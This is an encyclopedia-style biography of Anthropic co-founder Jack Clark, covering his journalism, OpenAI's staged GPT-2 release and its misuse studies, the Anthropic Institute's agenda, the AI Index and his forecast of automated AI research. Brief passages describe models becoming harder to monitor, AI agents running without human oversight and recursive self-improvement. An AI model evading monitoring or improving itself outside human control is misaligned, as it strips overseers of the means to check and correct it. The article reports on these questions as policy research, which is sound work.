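# Jack Clark: AI Policy Work at OpenAI and Anthropic

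## From technology reporter to Anthropic co-founder

Jack Clark (born 1988) is a British-born co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He has been its Head of Public Benefit since March 2026. He began as a technology journalist, became policy director of OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, and then ran Anthropic's policy work for more than five years. At OpenAI he took part in the staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, in which the laboratory published smaller versions first while it studied how people might misuse the largest. He writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, and has co-chaired the AI Index, Stanford's yearly report of data on the field. He has also briefed legislators and diplomats. People in government and the AI industry have criticized his public warnings about AI.

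### Journalism and OpenAI

Clark finished a degree in English literature and creative writing in 2009 and worked as a reporter until 2016. At The Register, a British technology news site, he covered data centres and distributed systems, in which many computers work on one job. At Bloomberg he covered AI. ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a short biography from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists supercomputers and neural networks among his subjects. The two beats were related, because the large models of the following decade came out of the kind of data centre he had written about.

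Clark left for OpenAI in 2016. His editor then, Alistair Barr, told him it was a bad idea, and years later published an article about giving him that advice. The advice was reasonable enough, because OpenAI had started only in December 2015, as a non-profit research laboratory with no product. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing power, and released ChatGPT in 2022. Clark worked first on strategy and communications and then became policy director.

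A policy director at an AI laboratory handles its dealings with governments and thinks about the public consequences of what its researchers build. The director meets officials, testifies, drafts proposals and sits on expert groups. Clark, for example, has co-chaired a group on how to classify AI systems at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions that Anthropic's policy team makes suggestions to lawmakers on matters such as the regulation of investment in AI infrastructure. Within the laboratory, the director tells researchers how outsiders might use a new model and argues about whether and in what form to publish it, as happened with GPT-2. Officials usually know much less about the models than the laboratory does, so much of the work with both officials and researchers is explanation, which may be why a reporter could do it.

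### The founding of Anthropic

Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven had worked at OpenAI (The Week, *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, explained the break to Fortune in 2023. He said that building GPT-2 and GPT-3 had convinced a group inside OpenAI that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, but that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so safety research was also needed. He said the group trusted one another and wanted a company that started from both ideas.

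Other accounts emphasise different reasons for the departures. In December 2020, OpenAI said the departing staff were planning a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2023 that the founders had grown concerned that OpenAI had become too commercial. Amodei rejected that explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that neither OpenAI's deal with Microsoft nor commercialisation as such had driven the group out, and that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things, and that he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when one could pursue one's own.

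Anthropic was selling a commercial model within two years, which fits Amodei's denial better than the picture of a retreat into research. But the company's conduct in 2023 is weak evidence of what seven people felt in 2020, and the fullest account comes mostly from one interested party. Clark, who worked on policy rather than training models, may have weighed things differently.

Anthropic's unusual legal form matters for Clark's present job. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit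 Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock. Clark and the six other founders hold a separate special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

### The change of March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a new internal research body. Clark, who wanted to move to this work, became its head with the title Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck, until then head of external affairs, became Head of Public Policy and took over the work Clark had been leading. She had earlier run entrepreneurship programmes at the payments company Stripe and worked on public diplomacy at the White House National Security Council.

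Clark denied that the move was directly connected to a lawsuit Anthropic had filed against the US government days earlier. The suit challenged the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, which would stop its customers from using its models in their work for the Department of Defense. Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that Clark had been considering such a move since November 2025 and attributed it mainly to the pace of AI progress. He expected powerful AI, Anthropic's term for systems far beyond those of 2025 ("a country of geniuses in a datacenter"), by the end of 2026 or early 2027. He also found that over the previous year he had spent more time on policy matters such as SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, than on AI research and development and other subjects he cared about.

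The Public Policy team, which tripled in size during 2025, argues for positions Anthropic already holds on model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure, the protection of household energy bills, and what the company calls democratic leadership in AI. The Institute works on questions where the company has no settled answer, or at least has announced none, and its task is to publish what it finds. Their work will overlap in practice, because people will use findings about job losses or cyberattacks in policy arguments.

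Clark's staff came largely from three existing teams.

The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, especially in hacking and other areas that bear on national security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, by November 2026 the team was also building prototype defences, and its projects included a service that looks for security flaws in open-source software at the maintainers' request.

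The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI and how it affects them. A week after the Institute opened, the team published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. According to Anthropic's page *Societal Impacts*, the team also helps change Claude's behaviour in response to what it learns, so the researchers are to some extent studying a product they help to shape.

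The Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs, firms and growth, mainly through the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring dataset on how people use AI tools across occupations and countries. The team, now listed as *Economics*, also funds outside research.

The Institute started with about 30 people, and Clark told Field that he expected the number to double every year. Three founding hires reflected its plans for growth. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind with a fellowship at Yale Law School, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek took leave from an economics chair at the University of Virginia to study how very advanced AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, would connect the economics work with model training. Another group would forecast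 AI progress.

Clark has not been Anthropic's head of policy since March 2026, though many web pages still call him that. NPR's Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) gave his new title in September, in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, and he still held it in November. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Dastin (2026) in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. As of December 2026, Clark leads the Institute and Cuéllar leads policy. The announcement of Cuéllar's appointment did not mention Heck, and it is unclear whether she still runs the Public Policy team under him.

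### The research agenda

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the questions that the Institute intends to study, under four headings. The list includes very few answers, and some of the questions are odd for a company to ask about its own business.

Under "economic diffusion", the spread of AI through the economy, the staff ask what happens to firms if three people can do what once took 300. They ask how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the junior work that paralegals and young programmers learn from. They also ask whether AI companies and governments could together slow or speed the adoption of AI in a given sector, roughly as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* singled out this last idea as new from an AI laboratory, understandably, since such "dials" would limit the company's own sales.

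The Frontier Red Team does most of the work on "Threats and resilience." A model that gets better at biology or programming also gets better at helping people make weapons or break into computers, and the researchers want to know whether attackers or defenders gain more. Capabilities can also change within months, while regulation, insurance and infrastructure take years to respond. The Institute also asks what would serve as the equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, perhaps linking companies with states as well as states with each other.

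The third heading, "AI systems in the wild", covers how people interact with AI once it is in use. If a large share of a population consults the same few models, people's beliefs and even their writing may grow more alike, and the staff hope to find ways to measure this. Another project would measure how much Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave, influences the model after release. The legal questions are more speculative. One is whether naval law on abandoned ships might help courts deal with AI agents that run without human oversight.

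The fourth is AI-driven research and development, where the Institute's position inside a laboratory matters most. An economist at a university can study the labour market without Anthropic's help, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory can see how much of its research the models are doing. Automated AI R&D means AI research done without humans, up to a model training its own successor. If each successor did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement, a very fast version of which is known as an intelligence explosion. The staff want to measure how quickly AI research is moving, to provide early warnings. They propose a "fire drill" to test how laboratory leaders, boards and governments make decisions under such conditions. They also ask where anyone could intervene to slow the process, and whether companies or governments should have that power.

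The Institute also promised to release more detailed Economic Index data more often, to publish research on where society most needs to invest against AI-enabled threats, and to report how much AI tools had sped up Anthropic's work. It expected to influence the company as well. The agenda gives Project Glasswing as an example. This programme, which drew on analyses of cyber threats, gave selected organisations access to a restricted Anthropic model so that they could secure their software.

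### Studying the company from inside

The Institute is distinctive entirely because it has access to information available only to developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time). That access depends on being part of Anthropic, which gains or loses by what the Institute publishes. This leaves open whether the Institute can report findings that would hurt the company.

Field asked Clark a version of this question in March. He answered that the founders share "similar values" on disclosure, that a public benefit corporation need not act only for financial gain, and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed the week before on the importance of openness even when it brings bad publicity. He also said that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its safety spending as "not a cost center but a profit center". He said the company decides week by week how to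 divide computing power between the research and commercial products, and has set no fixed share aside.

These answers may well be sincere, but they describe an understanding among colleagues, not a rule that would bind the company if the colleagues changed their minds. The remark about profit also implies that research pays for itself when it makes customers trust Anthropic, but not when it makes them trust it less. Axios called the Institute partly "a positioning play" for a company whose brand is responsibility. Clark replied that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story", benefits as well as risks.

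The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to an outside check. The Institute wrote its agenda with the Trust and expects its research to inform the trustees' decisions. How much protection this gives depends on the Trust's strength, which critics doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the Trust looks like a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. An essay summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, more harshly describes the company's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. Clark is on the founders' side of this arrangement, and Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put his fortune at $23.3 billion after the company's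 shares began trading.

The Institute's publications are better evidence of its teams' independence than anyone's statements about it. In October 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used internal records to study the company's workforce. By August, AI agents that staff were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Nobody outside the company could have done this study, and the result on junior hiring is awkward for a company that publicly expresses concern about jobs. But the study also found more code per person and more sales per representative, which Anthropic could use to advertise Claude.

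Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) that analyses from AI laboratories often answer the laboratories' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. It had run a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude and analysed the results independently, though Anthropic's staff still collected the data.

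## The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, Clark was already dealing with how much a laboratory should show outsiders. On 14 February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

### The model and the fears about it

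GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. Given an opening, it can continue for a page or more by adding one likely word after another. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had posted and others had approved of. The model could also translate, summarise and answer questions to a limited extent, although OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects like Brexit.

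The staff were thinking more about GPT-2's successors than about GPT-2 itself. Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI's early scaling research had led them to expect that just enlarging the same design would produce much better models. They feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this, but a machine might make it far cheaper.

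OpenAI therefore published the smallest of the model's four versions, the code for generating text with it, and a paper. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quoted Clark as saying that the company was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that two or three more years of progress might change that.

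### From February to November

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next model.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, a simple detector, part of the training data |
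| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported that the last step of the staged release came on 5 November.

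Between releases, four research groups worked with OpenAI on the larger versions, in studies meant to inform its release decision. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with it. A group at the University of Oregon looked for biases. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors would still work after someone trained the model further on specialised text. OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from commercial use and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission, but only on safety grounds.

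In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model. It did not say how much misuse would be enough, or how convincing the text would have to be. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication. Without a threshold, it is hard to know whether any likely result would have stopped the release. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

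### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested stories that a person had picked from the model's output. In one group of readers, 72% judged these stories credible, against 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A propagandist who had an editor pick the stories could achieve roughly the same result. In a later study by Kreps and McCain, nobody selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Two hundred people per version each read one story online and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between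 the last two was not statistically significant.

Many readers could not follow the logic of the story they read, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model. The gap shows that releasing the full model added little risk, at least for this kind of misuse, but not that releasing the previous version had been safe. Staged release encourages this reasoning because each version becomes the baseline for judging the next.

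The detection results were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector could tell the full model's text from real web pages about 95% of the time. The company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector got 5% of each kind wrong, then among 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A simpler detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest version to 74% on the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%.

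The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, further trained four copies of GPT-2 on white-supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist texts. Each copy soon produced propaganda in the vocabulary of its sources. GROVER, a detector from another laboratory, missed most of it but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged texts from one account would be grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could use the model this way but did not establish whether any were doing so.

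OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Its staff found no malicious code and no large-scale misuse, only some talk of misusing the model, which had declined by mid-May. They attributed this talk to press coverage of the announcement, which was a problem for a release strategy that relied on such coverage. The findings mostly concern amateurs because, as Solaiman and colleagues pointed out, OpenAI could not observe states or sophisticated criminals in this way. Those groups were the most likely to have the means and the motive.

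### Clark's part

Clark is the report's third author, after Irene Solaiman and Miles Brundage, in a list ordered by contribution. OpenAI also credits him and six others for the February announcement. He spoke about GPT-2 at the Global Engagement Center, a US government office that countered foreign disinformation, and raised the subject in Congress that year.

The best evidence of Clark's thinking at the time is 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up...*, a podcast interview recorded on the day of the announcement. He described himself as a translator who spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He compared OpenAI to a lawn-mower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by announcing that the mower sometimes leaks oil. He said that journalists felt the flaws of AI got too little coverage, and that giving them a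 concrete case might lead to a better discussion.

Clark presented this as a hypothesis about the press. Brundage talked more about the decision itself, and said that laboratories had held back models before, but had not openly done so because of possible misuse. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, also thought Brundage had been heavily involved. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) traced the reasoning to an earlier paper on malicious uses of AI, on which Brundage was the lead author. Clark helped make the case for the staged release and did much of the explaining, but it was not his alone, and the record does not show who had the final say.

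### The objections

Many researchers thought the staged release was a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had given a few journalists, but not the public, access to the full model, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" had followed. Clark partly conceded the criticism in his lawn-mower remark, since the aim was to draw attention. His colleague Amanda Askell answered in the same interview that OpenAI was openly telling people what it was withholding and why, so that they could disagree.

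The Next Web judged that the press had focused on the withheld model and largely ignored the questions Clark wanted to raise. Others were more positive. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of the Partnership. A writer for Lawfare approved of sharing the model with trusted partners, arguing that secrecy would otherwise favour the largest institutions.

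The objection from open science was more substantial. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. A bomb kills people whether or not they know about it, but a faked picture loses most of its power once everyone knows pictures can be faked. On this view, publicity protects the public from fakes in the way secrecy protects it from bombs. Zhang added that researchers need published models to check results and build on them. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

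Zhang's argument is stronger for photographs than for spam, which does harm through volume even when it fools nobody. He also allowed that a short delay might be sensible and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, which it never did. OpenAI responded by giving researchers sample outputs and access through partnerships. Howard could not decide whether a delay was right. It would give people time to prepare, as security researchers do when they warn of a flaw before publishing it. But he estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford but the small groups who might build defences could not.

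Other people could copy the model. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a copy too but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. He conceded in *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original.

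OpenAI had said in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that it only wanted to limit their number at first and gain time for discussion. It gained about six months. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could replicate the model whatever OpenAI did.

### Clark's second thoughts

Clark revisited the release in June 2024, when he was at Anthropic. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly years later and with much better models, and that the effects so far had been milder than he expected. The most disruptive use, producing low-grade web pages to make money, was not on the list. He thought the team had gone wrong by imagining an "evil OpenAI", an opponent with their own skills and resources. Few such opponents exist, and misuse spread when companies gave the models simple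 interfaces that anybody could use.

He concluded that people who understand a technology can foresee what it will eventually be used for, but are poor at predicting when, on what scale and with how much harm. This matters a great deal if they use the forecast to justify a law now. Waiting is not necessarily safe either, because they may also expect a risk later than it arrives.

Clark also thought OpenAI had offered too little evidence. It had tested how readers responded to synthetic news, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. Its evidence in February 2019 consisted of fluent samples and a list of possible misuses. Anthropic made a comparable choice in April 2026, with stronger evidence of danger, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded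 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Holding GPT-2 back may even have been counterproductive. Clark suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can test that, but the Brown students did set out to show that the delay rested on a false belief about how hard replication was. Replication would have become easier anyway as training costs fell. Using deliberately generous figures, Clark estimated that training such a model cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the 2024 cost at about $20.

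Clark then turned to regulation in general, arguing that governments seldom give back powers, so whatever power a state receives over AI today is the least it will have in future. He had therefore come to doubt several ideas then popular among people worried about AI: licences to develop AI systems, rules that make it harder to release large open models, a worldwide pause in development, and new agencies to check compliance. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because he thought it had discouraged the building of reactors. He also thought that people who expect AI to destroy humanity can come to see any measure as justified, and so fail to notice how unpopular their proposals are.

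The claim about power is too strong as a general law. In 1985, for example, the United States abolished its Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled air fares and routes. Clark was also arguing against rules that would have bound his own employer, although a large laboratory can usually afford a licence more easily than its smaller rivals can. Still, he wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected. He was not sure anyone had worked out how much liberty it would take away, or what opportunities would be lost if the fears proved wrong. In a later issue, Clark explained that he aired such doubts deliberately because he thought many people in AI policy were overconfident.

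In February 2019, OpenAI recommended that governments systematically monitor how AI spreads and affects society, and measure what it can do. Clark still thought this was a good idea, however the technology developed. Much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve, and measurement can at least show which assumptions are wrong.

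## Measuring AI progress: the AI Index, Import AI and government monitoring

Clark's interest in measurement comes from his belief, stated on his website, that the greatest challenge of the century is making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. He believes that if people close the gap between what technologists know and what everyone else knows, they will "naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability".

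The first part of this is easy to accept, since a legislature that has only just learned of a technology is unlikely to write a good law about it. The word "naturally" is doubtful, because good information may be necessary for a sensible response but does not guarantee one. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and emissions kept rising for decades afterwards.

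### The AI Index

The AI Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term Stanford project. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived it because he thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI. The first edition tracked at least 18 measures, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. These measures included published papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings, and how close programs came to human performance in tasks such as speech recognition. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped pay for it. Shoham admitted it was still very US-centric.

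The Index has since grown to nine chapters, with medicine, education and public opinion among the subjects. Its staff do some analysis but get much of their data from others, such as LinkedIn and the consultancy McKinsey. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from 2024. It also reports that one model earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analogue clocks got only about half of them right.

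Sources disagree about Clark's role in the AI Index, but most of it is clear from its annual reports. He sat on the first steering committee and was still an ordinary member when Shoham, Perrault and colleagues published *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (2018). He held the same position in January 2020, when Maguire (2020) interviewed him for *The Artificial Intelligence Index*. By March 2021 he and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International were co-directors, according to the staff list in Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). They were still listed as co-directors in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Stanford HAI (2022) called Clark "co-chair" in an announcement, which may be where that title comes from.

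Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) once again lists Clark as a committee member. His website dates his work with the Index from 2017 to 2024, but only his co-directorship ended in 2024. In January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) named him as a continuing member of the committee, which Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Perrault now co-chair.

Senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have referred to earlier editions of the *AI Index*, according to its page on Stanford HAI's website. The OECD has posted chapters on its AI policy site, under its profile of Jack Clark. When the Index's staff surveyed more than 140 readers in 2020, many wanted to compare countries, so the staff added comparative data to the 2021 edition and improved an online tool that ranks countries. The tool has since grown from 26 countries to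 36.

None of this shows that the Index has changed any particular decision. A ranking could even do some harm if ministers delayed safety rules to climb it. Clark has written about the pressure on countries to forgo regulation in order to be competitive.

The Index also depends on tests that become too easy as models improve. In 2021 its staff were already reporting this problem with language models, even on a test that researchers had built to replace one that models had mastered. Gil and Perrault wrote in 2026 that the leading laboratories were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm developers' results. They described the Index as neutral in a field where interested parties produce much of the data. Its steering committee, however, includes people from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce, and the 2026 edition puts Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of its closest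 Chinese rival. Clark's place on the committee raises the question of whether he influenced that comparison, though there is no sign that he did.

### Import AI

A committee produces the Index once a year, while Clark alone selects what goes into Import AI, which usually comes out every week. In a typical issue he summarises a few recent research papers, adds a passage headed "Why this matters" to each, and finishes with a short science-fiction story. An old biography on the OECD's site gives the readership as more than ten thousand experts, and Clark's website now gives it as 70,000 people.

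Import AI's back issues record what seemed important at the time, and Clark often cites them by number when he returns to a subject. They are not a fair sample of AI research, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures and a newsletter writer picks the striking ones. A reader who relied on Import AI alone would probably think progress is smoother than it is.

### Measurement by governments

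In August 2021 Clark and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, proposed that governments do much of this work themselves. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measuring continually to detect changes.

Some of the measuring would cover systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis software worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The next year NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing rather than occasional audits like these, because companies keep updating their software and a system may fail a test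 it passed the year before.

Governments would also track systems still in development by counting papers in each field, following scores on standard tests and estimating how much computing power developers use. Researchers had worked on facial recognition and synthetic video for well over a decade before either became a political problem, so officials could have anticipated both problems. If AI tools for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, a government could put money into defence.

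Universities and companies could do part of the work, but Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the aims and keep the core data. Otherwise, industry might be evaluating its own systems. Civil servants would also learn enough about AI to advise their colleagues. The results could show whether products complied with the law. Governments could also publish rankings of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, which would give companies a reason to improve. The paper recommends starting with small pilot projects, such as tracking the use of AI in particular jobs or working out who controls the talent, data and chips needed for AI.

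Whittlestone and Clark thought the most likely failure was a measurement office whose findings nobody used, so they proposed starting with questions that officials already needed answered. A limitation stated in a footnote now looks more serious. Governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer gets, although the paper allows some confidential sharing about security threats.

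Customer access was a reasonable start in 2021, but customers cannot examine a model that a laboratory keeps for itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and calls for whistleblower protection and compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. Without these reports, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, new systems would surprise officials, who would pass hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement that suited its own interests. Governments have since built some measurement capacity. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. But much of the measurement that Clark wanted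 governments to be responsible for now happens inside companies, including at the Anthropic Institute, which he runs.

Clark had earlier suggested a larger role for private bodies. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), he and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the results to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The regulators would work out how to achieve them and compete for customers on cost and efficiency. A regulator that missed its targets could lose its licence. A government might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and engineers would have a commercial reason to invent better methods of oversight. A later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), applies the scheme to AI in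 hiring, where a regulator would have to show that it prevented discrimination.

A regulator might go easy on the companies that pay it. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a case where private oversight failed. They also concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. This makes the idea a better fit for commercial drones, their main example, than for frontier models, which only a few companies build. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such markets mathematically, also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the regulators. Since governments would have to check the results, the scheme needs the kind of public measurement that Clark proposed a year later.

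### From benchmarks to a forecast

In May 2026, Clark devoted issue 455 of Import AI to one long essay. He estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was about a 60% chance of AI R&D being automated by the end of 2028, meaning that a frontier model would train its successor unaided. He called the view reluctant and based it mostly on public test results.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
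|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fixing real problems in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproducing a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
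| Training speed-up | Making the training program of a small model run faster | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

For the last of these, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

The argument starts from the fact that AI systems are software, and models can now write software. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that models can also work alone for much longer than before. Many research tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours, which is within that range. The other tests cover skills closer to research. Models can also manage other models, so one can divide a large project among many.

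Clark thinks very little AI research needs more than this. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But researchers mostly make a working system bigger, see what breaks and repair it. A model without original ideas could do that, though more slowly than a model with them. Clark adds that companies are spending enormous sums to automate this work.

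Clark reached 60% by judging the results in the table as a whole, not by calculation. Each test covers one part of the job, usually a part where a computer can check the answer. He acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. The most relevant test, PostTrainBench, is also the least favourable to the models. It measures how well they can improve small language models with further training, as laboratories do before a release. The best systems scored 25% to 28% by April 2026, compared with 51% for human researchers.

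Clark gave 30% as his probability for 2027. If he meant by the end of 2027, there is a 70% chance that 2028 begins without automated AI R&D. Subtracting that 30% from his 60% for the end of 2028 leaves a 30% chance that it arrives during 2028. If it has not arrived before then, the chance that it arrives that year is therefore 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. So Clark expects the odds to rise from one year to the next, which makes sense if models keep getting better.

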